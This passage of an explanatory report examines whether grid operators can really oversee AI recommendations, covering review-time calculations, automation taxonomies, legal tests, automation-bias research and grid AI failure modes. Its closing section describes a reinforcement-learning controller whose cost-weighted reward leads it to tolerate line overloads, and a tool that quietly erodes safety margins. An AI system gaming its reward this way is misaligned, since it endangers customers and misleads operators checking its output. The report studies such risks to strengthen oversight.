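Inspectors who watch shifts can see things that logs don't record, such as an operator checking a recommendation against a wall display or phoning a neighboring control room. But operators probably check more carefully when an inspector is watching, and an inspector who comes for a week in mild weather is unlikely to see an emergency. The best substitute for seeing one is to go through the logs of a past storm with the operators who worked it and ask what they knew when they approved each action.

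### How much checking one operator can do

A hypothetical grid company can illustrate how to calculate whether an operator has enough time to review an AI system's recommendations. The company serves a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts. Its AI system recommends redispatch (changing how much each power plant generates) and switching (taking lines and other equipment in or out of service). One operator must approve each recommendation before anyone carries it out. The system makes 30 recommendations per 12-hour shift in calm weather and 25 an hour in storms.

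An independent check takes the operator four minutes, which covers looking at the underlying readings, running the contingency analysis with and without the proposed action, and considering whether something else would work better. In calm weather, checking all 30 recommendations takes 120 minutes of the 720-minute shift, or a sixth of the operator's time, which is demanding but feasible. The work is not spread evenly, however. If ten of the recommendations arrive during the hour around sunset, checking them takes 40 minutes of that hour.

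In a storm, checking all 25 recommendations that arrive each hour, at 4 minutes each, would take 100 minutes. If *n* recommendations arrive per hour, each check takes *c* minutes and the operator has *T* minutes per hour to spare, the operator can check at most a share *T*/(*nc*) of them, up to a maximum of one. An operator at the invented company who did nothing else could check 60/100, or 15 of the 25. If phone calls and alarms take up half the hour, the share falls to 30%. One operator therefore cannot be judging every recommendation, even if the procedure requires it.

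Letting unchecked recommendations wait doesn't solve the problem. A new one arrives every 2.4 minutes on average, and the queue grows by at least ten an hour. By the time the operator reached them, the grid would have changed. A second operator would help, but during a storm the two would have only 20 minutes an hour between them for everything else.

Four minutes may be too long an estimate for checking a recommendation about a familiar problem. Experienced people often recognize a situation within seconds, as Klein found with firefighters, and an operator who glances at a recommendation and sees that it is right has exercised judgment, especially if the operator had already noticed the overload and had a remedy in mind. A glance is less likely to be enough in a storm, when the situation is more often new and the operator may first learn of the problem from the recommendation. A reviewer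 of a real company should time its operators' checks instead of assuming a figure.

The calculation also doesn't measure how good the recommendations are. If the AI chooses better than a hurried operator would, it may make the invented company's grid safer. Even then, the company could not count the operator's approval as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

### Levels and modes of automation

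Labeling systems by their level of automation lets a reviewer compare them, but the available schemes can classify the same system differently. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, presents the most detailed scheme. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

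The scale for decisions and actions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself and tells the person progressively less, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

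The invented company's system is at level 4 because it suggests one action and leaves the operator to approve it and have it carried out. The separate stages are most useful for assessing forecasting tools, which automate much of the analysis and none of the decision. An operator who has no other estimate of tomorrow's demand may still have little left to decide. The scale's weakness is that it describes how a system is designed rather than how it is used. The invented company's system stays at level 4 even in a storm, when the operator has to leave at least ten of the 25 suggestions each hour unchecked.

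The Department of Energy's distinction between AI-assisted and AI-directed control has the same weakness and is less detailed, because it depends only on who acts on the equipment. It would class the invented company's system as AI-assisted in any weather. A rough distinction was probably good enough in 2024, when the department thought autonomous control was unlikely in the near future. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes how the department has since begun to fund AI tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time. A reviewer will need finer categories to tell such tools apart.

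NERC distinguishes three modes. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without that supervision. NERC also warns about a human who is in the loop "in name only", which fits the invented company's operator during a storm. This warning is more useful to a reviewer than the three labels because it concerns what people do, not how the vendor designed the product.

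The schemes agree fairly well about a system that acts after a 60-second countdown unless the operator stops it. It is level 6, AI-directed, with a human on the loop. If the company cut the countdown to five seconds, the veto would become almost worthless, but none of these labels would change. The schemes agree less about a system whose approval button sends the command straight to the equipment. That system is level 5 with a human in the loop, but the Department of Energy's terms don't settle whether the person or the AI is acting. A reviewer can avoid much of this confusion by recording the level from the design documents and the mode from the logs, and explaining any difference between them.

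The industry may eventually settle on a common scheme. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes an Electric Power Research Institute project to produce a framework covering autonomy levels, ways systems fail, and tiers for different uses. The founding members include NERC and PJM, as well as Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products. Technology providers and utilities would both fill in templates documenting the risks. The utilities' templates are more promising for finding where AI has taken over human judgment, since only utilities can report how their operators use a tool.

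### Legal tests of replacement

Laws and government rules also have to distinguish AI that matters to a decision from AI that merely helps with it. None of the three tests below would bind the invented grid company if it were American and privately owned, but a reviewer can borrow their wording, and it helps to know what each test would miss.

Under OMB's memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, among other things, critical infrastructure or public safety. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human oversees it. The memorandum would apply to an agency such as the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage network in the Pacific Northwest. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, have someone independent review its impact assessment, train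 the people who operate it and monitor it afterwards.

The article "a" matters here, because a decision can have more than one principal basis. In a storm, the invented company's recommendations are clearly a principal basis for the operator's actions, since the operator has no time to form another. In calm weather, the operator checks each recommendation independently, so the company could argue that the check is the real basis. But the recommendation still determines which problem the operator looks at and which remedy the operator considers first. It would be hard to deny that this makes it a principal basis, so the system is probably high-impact in calm weather too.

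OMB's memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions in the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, and an agency official who disagrees must explain why in writing. Under a footnote, AI can be part of a chain of decisions in such a category without being high-impact if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis. An agency could use the footnote to exempt a demand forecast that feeds into later decisions, even though everyone making those decisions relies on it. The memorandum also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum safeguards, so a reviewer should check how long a "pilot" has been running.

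Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a provider treat a system in a high-risk category as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

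The exemption matters only if the system is a safety component. If the invented company's system is one, its provider would probably argue that the recommendations are preparatory. This argument is weak because a recommendation to open a particular line influences the outcome about as directly as advice can. The provider would have a better case if the operator chose an action first and the AI then checked it for errors. This order also protects the operator's judgment better, so in this case the exemption gives providers a reason to choose a sensible design.

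The main difficulty with Article 6(3) is that the provider assesses the system according to its intended purpose before selling it, when no logs from the customer's control room exist. A tool sold to prepare requests for an analyst's review may end up settling most of them because the analyst stops reading them.

California's test is much wider. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the state's existing definition of an automated decision system. It covers scores, classifications and recommendations that "assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affect people. The definition applies to an inventory of high-risk systems used by state agencies. Since assisting is enough, nobody has to determine whether the operator really checks the system's output. The invented company's recommendations assist discretionary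 decisions in any weather.

It is less certain whether they would count as high-risk. The decisions must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the examples are housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The list omits infrastructure but is not exhaustive, and losing power in a freeze is surely significant. "Assist or replace" is a good rule for deciding what goes into an inventory, but it puts decisions that people still make in the same class as those they only approve.

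The table applies all six classifications to the invented company's system.

| Classification | Calm weather | Storm | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Level 4 for selecting a decision | Level 4 | Design of the system |
| Department of Energy | AI-assisted | AI-assisted | Who acts on the equipment |
| NERC | Human in the loop | Human in the loop, partly in name only | Whether a person approves each action, and how genuinely |
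| OMB, "principal basis" | Probably high-impact | High-impact | Weight of the output in the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Probably not exempt, if a safety component | Same | Intended purpose and influence on the outcome |
| California, "assist or replace" | Covered; high-risk status uncertain | Same | Whether the output assists a decision that affects people |

### Signs of displacement

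Most of these labels stay the same when the weather changes, so a reviewer also needs evidence from the control room. Five signs are worth looking for, though any of them can mislead.

Operators who accept nearly every recommendation may have stopped judging them, or the recommendations may be good. Experiments have found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, in several kinds of work. But the overall acceptance rate barely differs between careful and careless operators when few recommendations are bad. If ten out of 1,000 are bad, an operator who catches all ten accepts 99%, and one who never looks accepts 100%. The reviewer should instead find recommendations that later proved bad and count how many the operator refused. A low acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that operators are using their judgment either, because the software may log recommendations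 that expired unread as refusals.

The speed of approvals is better evidence if the reviewer knows how long a check takes. If operators at the invented company usually approved recommendations within 20 seconds, they usually could not have made the four-minute check after the recommendation appeared. But they might have made it earlier if they were already working on the overload, or checked several related recommendations together before quickly approving them all. Records of which screens they had open would help show whether they made the check. Slow approvals are weak evidence of checking, because the operator may have been doing something else, such as talking on the phone.

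Staff cuts can make a temporary reliance on AI permanent. California's outage tool reviews in minutes the requests that used to take analysts about 40 staff hours a day. If a grid company with such a tool moved its analysts to other work, it would no longer have enough staff time to review requests without the tool. But control rooms also lose people through retirements and mergers, and a company may need fewer people because it has stopped doing a task. AI can also displace human judgment without staff cuts if the same number of people now approve many more actions. The number of decisions per person per hour is therefore a better indicator than headcount.

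An operator also needs some information that doesn't come from the AI to judge its recommendations. If the operator sees only the AI's summary of a problem, they can check whether the recommendation follows from the summary but not whether the summary is true. A second screen doesn't help if it displays the same summary in another format. Still, operators depended on shared sensors and a shared state estimator long before AI, so shared data alone doesn't show that AI has taken over their judgment. The reviewer should ask what the operator could consult if the AI's summary looked wrong, such as raw readings, a field crew or a neighboring grid company.

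The last sign is that nobody has practised the fallback, which is how staff operate when the AI system is switched off or wrong. There may be a written procedure that no one on the current shift has ever used. Assessors can easily ask when each operator last did the job by hand, and a long gap is hard to excuse. The lack of a drill is weak evidence soon after a system arrives, because staff were doing the work themselves a few months earlier. A successful annual drill also doesn't prove that operators use their judgment on other days.

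These five signs often have a common cause, so a reviewer shouldn't treat them as independent evidence. For example, a staff cut alone can lead to faster approvals and fewer drills.

For the invented company, the storm entry in the inventory depends on how many recommendations the operator approved. If the logs record 25 approvals an hour from one operator, at least ten had no independent check of the kind the company relies on, and the reviewer should record displacement unless the operator can show that they reached those decisions some other way. If the logs record 12 approvals and 13 refusals or lapses, the operator may have checked every action that went ahead, though they may have ignored some good advice. The reviewer should leave the calm-weather entry open until they can tell from the logs whether operators spend anything like the 120 minutes that checking requires.

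## How operators perform when AI does part of their work

Logs from the invented grid company might show that its operators have time in calm weather to check all 30 recommendations, but not whether they would notice a bad one. Psychologists have studied that question since long before today's AI, mostly with students and pilots in simulators, and medical researchers have recently begun to study it with doctors who use AI.

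Automation bias can appear within a single shift. So can the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who only supervises an automatic system loses awareness and readiness. Over months or years, people may also lose skills they no longer use.

### What automation leaves to people

Much of this research goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which argued that in industrial plants and aircraft, designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks tend to be the hardest, because designers can't specify unusual cases in advance. Operators must then handle these cases without the daily practice on easier ones that used to prepare people for them.

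One of the tasks left to operators is monitoring the automation. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy a number without noticing what it is.

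Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in asking people to supervise a machine that decides better than they do. If software weighs more factors than a person can in the time available, the operator can judge only whether its decision looks acceptable. At a grid company, a sound recommendation that relieves several overloaded lines at once may look as odd as a mistaken one.

The argument applies more to some AI tools than to others. An operator who uses a chatbot to find the right page of a procedure does less searching but still practices judging the state of the grid. A tool that recommends which line to switch does some of that judging, so the operator gets less practice at it.

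### Automation bias

Automation bias usually starts with a sensible habit. A tool that alerts the operator to problems is nearly always right, so the operator, who has other work to do, checks the underlying readings less often. Nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit. When the tool eventually fails to raise an alert, the operator isn't checking the readings and misses the problem. Psychologists call this an error of omission. If the operator follows wrong advice from the tool despite contrary evidence, that is an error of commission.

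In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on both errors. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when a gauge or map point needed a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

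Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

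These students knew that the aid could make mistakes. On average, they estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94% both for raising alerts and for giving correct instructions. A label with the warning "AI can make mistakes" would therefore have given them no new information. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

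The aid still improved the students' overall results. Those who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But a student who followed every prompt and never acted without one would have scored 88, so human supervision added very little to what the aid would have achieved alone.

Whether the aid was worth having depends on how serious the errors are. With it, the students responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer of the 12 where it failed. If an error on one of those 12 was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary error, the aid did more harm than good. Errors in a control room can differ by far more than that, since missing a small fuel saving hardly matters but opening the wrong line during a storm can cut off power to a city.

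Experienced professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Yet nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message alone. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

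Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed many such experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. At the invented company, this happens during a storm, when phone calls and alarms can take up half of the operator's time.

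### Taking back control

An operator who runs a process by hand constantly makes small predictions. For example, they change a power plant's output, expect the flow on a line to fall, and check whether it does. This keeps their understanding of the grid up to date. When operators approve someone else's actions instead, they make fewer predictions, and their understanding becomes outdated without any obvious sign. If the AI system then fails, the operator can't choose what to do next until they work out what state the grid is in and what the system had been doing.

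Operators need time to build a picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Grid operators generally have 30 minutes after a failure to make the grid secure against the next one, so an operator who starts with no picture of the grid's state could spend most of that time forming one. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, leaving the operator to take over once the fault is too large for the automation to handle.

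In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, and then take back control when the system failed. Those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions on their own after the failure. How much control people had kept while the system was working made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following it.

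Performance also depends on which part of the work people keep. In a later experiment with 30 people, Endsley and David Kaber compared several ways of dividing a control task (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999). People recovered worse from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the actions, but automating the choice between options reduced their workload. That is mildly encouraging for a design in which the AI recommends and the operator carries out the switching, though other experiments are less favorable to automating the choice.

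Wickens, Onnasch, Manzey and a colleague published a meta-analysis in 2014 of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and correlated the ranks for automation with the ranks for performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of +0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It was also associated with lower awareness of the situation (−0.29), although results were inconsistent across experiments.

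The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that analyzed information with automation that also selected an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable than it looks because at least two of the six experiments did not measure performance after a breakdown. If the pattern holds in control rooms, a tool that forecasts demand carries less of this risk than one that recommends redispatch, even if a person makes the final decision in both cases.

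Researchers disagree about whether it does hold there. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. In another of the four, air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation in either direction.

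Jamieson and Skraaning then published *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), which reports results from licensed nuclear power plant crews working through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of their control room. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation. They did not handle failures worse, and their workload did not show the fall that the meta-analysis would have predicted. This evidence deserves considerable weight because a nuclear control room resembles a grid control room much more closely than a student laboratory does.

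Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who did the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested their claim. ("DOA" means degree of automation, and the "lumberjack effect" is the trade-off, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder.) They pointed out that a valve in the plant did not close, but the software that guided crews through the procedures never failed. They also objected that, in the test of awareness, operators were asked which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the trade-off.

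The reply is right about what the nuclear experiment can show, but the experiment also answers a question that matters to a grid company. An operator may have to deal with a line failure while the AI system is working properly, or with a failure of the AI system itself. The nuclear crews' results suggest that automation need not make operators worse in the first situation and may help them, but give no evidence that operators would cope with the second. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question how far the trade-off applies to complex real work.

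### Loss of skill

Even an alert operator can be out of practice. Bainbridge writes that an experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots it in both directions. Physical skills like this deteriorate without use, so a former expert may become a beginner after years of monitoring. Knowledge fades as well, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

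Operators' loss of manual skill may go unnoticed for years. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had previously run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. A new AI system in a control room also relies on operators who learned to work without it. A successful test of the manual fallback in the system's first year would mostly measure skills that the operators acquired before it arrived.

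Some of the most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the video in real time. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, both before and after they had begun using such systems in other examinations. According to the review article *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.1%.

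This is a large drop, but the study was observational. It compared different patients at different times, and it did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if exposure to AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to having help, and a few weeks without it might reverse this. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, also advises caution in interpreting the finding.

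Some evidence points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally, and concluded that the AI-trained group did better on quality measures in their later independent work. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result. Still, a tool that shows beginners what they have overlooked could plausibly teach them to see it.

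Loss of skill among a grid company's operators is a reasonable concern but not an established fact. If it happened, the operators would become a less dependable fallback each year, and a risk estimate based on their skills at the time of approval would become too optimistic.

### When AI support helps

The same kind of colonoscopy system has improved detection while it is switched on. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of 400 patients with AI and 46.6% of 395 without it. The improvement was statistically significant among doctors who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, but not among less experienced ones. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have raised doubts about how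 much these systems help outside trials.

One likely reason for the Danish result is that the doctor can check the AI quickly. The AI marks a spot on an image the doctor is already looking at, and the doctor decides whether it is an adenoma, so a false mark takes only a second glance. The operator at the invented grid company needs four minutes and another run of the contingency analysis to check a recommendation properly. AI that points out a possible overload and shows the readings behind it is more like the colonoscopy system than AI that proposes a switching plan is.

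Operators can still miss problems even when the AI's output is easy to check. A doctor who waits for marks may miss an adenoma that the AI has not marked, just as the students in Skitka's study missed events when the aid gave no prompt. The total number of adenomas found can still rise if the AI adds more than the doctor misses by waiting for marks.

Evidence that automation reduces workload is weaker than vendors' claims might suggest. In twelve of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, participants reported how hard they had worked. With more automation, the reported workload was lower in six experiments, not clearly different in four and higher in two. Skitka's students found their task equally difficult with and without the aid, and the aid didn't free enough attention to improve their joystick work.

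Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made every decision and then had to check the computer too. This result casts doubt on any company's plan to save time with AI while a person reviews everything independently. In calm weather, proper checks take the invented company's operators 120 minutes a shift, so the AI saves them time only if it spares them more than 120 minutes of other work or if they skip some of the checks.

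### From cockpits and clinics to control rooms

None of these experiments tested grid operators using an AI tool. Evidence from other kinds of work can still be useful to a reviewer, but the differences between the jobs matter, and they have conflicting implications.

Grid operators have some advantages over Skitka's students. NERC has certified them, many have years of experience, and they work with colleagues and can phone a neighboring control room. They may also have to explain a mistake to investigators, while a student taking part for course credit risks very little. But the pilots in the engine-fire experiment were also professionals, and they made almost exactly the error they believed they should avoid. Radiologists at every level of experience have also read mammograms less accurately when software gave them wrong advice.

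Grid operators also face a difficulty that the experiments left out. The students knew that their gauges were always right, so any disagreement meant the aid was wrong. In a control room, a sensor may be stuck or the network model out of date, and the AI may be right to disregard a reading, so an operator who sees a conflict has to decide which source to believe. This makes bad advice harder to catch, and makes it harder for an investigator to say afterwards that the operator should have caught it.

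Failures were also common in the student experiment, at 12 in every 100 events. A company would be unlikely to buy a control-room tool that failed so often. If a tool failed once in several thousand recommendations, operators would make fewer errors, but research on vigilance suggests they would probably be less ready for each failure. The 65% figure is therefore not an estimate for grid operators, who could follow bad advice less often because they are experts or more often because failures would be so rare.

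The colonoscopy findings seem less transferable. Spotting a growth on a video is a visual skill that a doctor uses many times a week, and the doctor may not learn about a missed adenoma for years. A grid operator diagnoses problems by combining readings and often sees the result of an action within minutes. This feedback should help operators stay in practice if they still choose actions. It should help much less if they only approve them, because they learn that a good recommendation worked but not whether they would have thought of it.

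The evidence on automation bias is strong enough that a reviewer should assume it will occur in a control room unless the company shows otherwise. The evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem is weaker because of the nuclear results, and the evidence for skill loss from AI is weaker still.

### Training, prompts and explanations

Companies often propose to deal with over-reliance by telling operators to check the system's output. Skitka tested this in a second experiment, in which 144 students used the same flight program alone or in pairs. The first group received the usual instructions, which mentioned that they could verify the aid's output. The second was told that it must. The third was also told to verify, and was taught about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. Half of each group saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

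Neither the on-screen prompt nor the order to verify made a clear difference. Students with the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those ordered to verify followed 3.31, a gap small enough to be chance. Students who had learned about the two types of error followed 2.59, about a third fewer than those with the usual training, but still 43% of the bad advice. None of the measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to alert them.

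Working in pairs did not help either. The second student shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve multiplication problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about a colleague who only monitors. The result is still a warning for the invented company, which might hire a second operator for storms. Two people have twice as much time, but each may assume that the other is looking. Requiring two people to approve an action is no stronger a safeguard than requiring one if both rely on the same screen.

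Explanations are a popular remedy for over-reliance on AI. Choi and colleagues stress trustworthy and explainable AI as a way to promote "seamless interactions" between operators and AI, but seamlessness may be the wrong goal for a safety check, which works by interrupting. Skitka's students followed the aid even though they had information in front of them that contradicted it, so their problem was not a lack of information. A fluent explanation could even increase over-reliance if it persuades an operator that no check is needed.

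An explanation is more promising if it makes the check quicker. An operator can test "Losing line A would overload line B" by running the contingency analysis, but "This action improves system security" gives the operator nothing to test. Nuclear researchers have worked on a related idea, transparency, which means showing operators directly what the automation is responsible for and what it is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes tests of transparency in a full-scale simulator and, as the title indicates, reports benefits. But better overall performance doesn't prove that people have stopped over-relying on the automation, since Skitka's students also performed better overall with an aid they trusted too much. A reviewer should ask for results on the cases where the AI was wrong.

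Confidence scores could help operators who don't have time to check everything. In a storm, the invented company's operator can check at most 15 of the 25 recommendations that arrive each hour. The operator could check the 15 with the lowest scores and let the other ten through. This would work well if bad recommendations usually had low scores. But if the model gave them high scores, as it might in weather unlike any in its training data, they would be among the ten that nobody checked.

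To keep operators from losing their skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that would be impractical. A simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that its designers have not thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems rather than responses to particular events. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions when their role in the control room is to provide intelligence.

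Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to increase a computer's failures artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Making an AI give wrong advice on purpose during live operation would carry the same risk. Planting the wrong advice in simulator sessions avoids most of that risk and lets a company count how many errors its operators catch.

Operators need more practice as the AI gets better, because a system that fails only every few years gives them almost no experience of working without it. Bainbridge therefore expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training. A company that plans to pay for an AI tool by cutting staff hours should subtract the simulator hours its operators will need from the expected savings.

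## How AI systems fail in grid operation

An operator can spot some AI mistakes immediately, but others look like good advice until the grid is in trouble. How easy a mistake is to spot depends largely on what went wrong in the system or its data, so a risk review has to consider each possible failure separately.

The Department of Energy's 2024 summary sorted the risks of AI into four categories: unintentional failures, attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI, and compromise of AI software suppliers. The department listed bias, extrapolation and misalignment as unintentional failures.

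These categories help a company divide work between its engineers and its security staff, but they are less suited to a review of AI that replaces human judgment. Attackers' use of AI and data centers' demand for electricity belong in a separate review, because both can harm a grid that is run without AI. The scheme also has no separate category for models that become outdated, false statements by language models, operators' failure to notice errors, or a single fault that affects many companies.

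The scheme also sorts failures by intent, which may not be known at the time. A wrong voltage reading affects a model's output in the same way whether a sensor has stuck or an attacker has changed the value. A harmful software update may be sabotage or a programmer's mistake. In either case, the operator first has to recognize that the output is wrong.

### Gaps and bias in the data

Suppose a utility trains a model on past fault reports to decide which lines its crews should inspect. In a rural district with few instruments, many small faults went unrecorded, so the model rates the lines there as healthy. Crews then visit less often and record even fewer faults, so the next version of the model rates the lines as even healthier.

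The model's average accuracy could look excellent even while it fails in one district, because most of the lines are elsewhere. The warning sign is a higher error rate in that district, which the company can calculate only if it has another record of faults there, such as customers' calls. Line crews and customers would probably notice the problem before anyone in the control room.

Good operation also leaves gaps in the records, because operators have spent decades relieving overloads before they cause blackouts. A model trained on their logs therefore learns from many heavily loaded lines that did no harm and very few cases where nobody stepped in. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other security agencies from seven countries, also warns that rare safety-related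 cases are hard to capture in industrial data.

The pricing errors in Texas are a real case of harm from faulty data, though the software involved was conventional. The inspection example is hypothetical.

### Forecasts in weather the model has not seen

Extrapolation means using a model in conditions outside those in its training data. The invented grid company, which has a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts, can illustrate how extrapolation might affect a demand forecast.

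The invented company's demand model learned from winters in which the temperature never fell below −5°C. In those winters, each degree of cooling added 150 megawatts of demand, and the model assumes that this continues on colder days. In fact, each degree below −5°C adds 250 megawatts, perhaps because heat pumps become less efficient and switch on electric backup heaters. At a temperature of *T* degrees, where *T* is below −5, the forecast is too low by

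(250 − 150) × (−5 − *T*) megawatts.

At −15°C the forecast is 1,000 megawatts too low, a tenth of the invented company's peak demand. The company holds 600 megawatts of reserve, so it has to import the other 400 or cut off customers. At −11°C the error alone uses up the whole reserve. The company is at risk at milder temperatures too, because it also needs the reserve in case a power plant fails, and at −8°C the forecast error already takes up half of it.

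The usual test would not reveal this. Developers compare the model's forecasts with historical data they have set aside, but here that data would come from the same mild winters. Averaging several models trained on those winters would not help either, because they could agree closely and all be wrong. ERCOT has added a separate type of model for some extreme weather conditions, which is a more promising approach if that model has suitable data.

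The warning sign is a weather forecast below −5°C, which software can check for. An operator who remembers an earlier freeze may distrust the demand forecast without an alert, but a newer operator would see a plausible curve and no error message. Once the cold arrives, actual demand exceeds the forecast by a growing amount, but by then it may be too late to start a power plant that needs many hours to warm up.

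The error could also affect the invented company's redispatch recommendations. If those recommendations are based on the low forecast, an operator who checks them with a contingency analysis that uses the same forecast will find nothing wrong.

In February 2021, demand in Texas exceeded the planners' "extreme" case. That estimate was not a failure of AI, but learned controllers may have a similar problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) lists poor performance in rare disturbances and on unfamiliar grid layouts among the obstacles to using such controllers on real grids. Malik's design adds a check that simulates each action and blocks unsafe ones. In simulation, it did well on a large grid it had not been trained on, so the weakness may be reducible, at least for changes in layout.

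### Goals that leave something out

A misaligned AI system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly, for example by giving cost too much weight and reliability too little. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions on a simulated grid, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favor actions that earn more.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, designed a set of such tasks with grid companies. Their reward has three parts:

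*R* = α*S* + β*O* + η*C*

*S* rewards the program for keeping the grid running. *O* rewards spare capacity on the lines and turns negative when they overload. *C* penalizes energy losses and the cost of redispatch. The designers choose the weights α, β and η. If η is too large compared with β, the program can get a higher reward by tolerating an overload than by relieving it.

Conventional dispatch software also minimizes cost, but engineers normally give it line limits that an acceptable solution has to respect. The reward above only penalizes overloads, so a program trained on it may learn to overload a line when the savings outweigh the penalty.

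An AI system in a control room might do damage gradually. If a company trained a redispatch tool mainly to save fuel, costs could fall for months while lines ran closer to their limits. Each recommendation would pass the operator's check because no line exceeded its limit, but the company would lose the extra margin that operators used to keep. Engineers who compare margins from one season to the next are more likely to notice this than the operator on shift. Costs and margins falling together would be the warning sign, although better forecasting could also let a company run safely with less margin.

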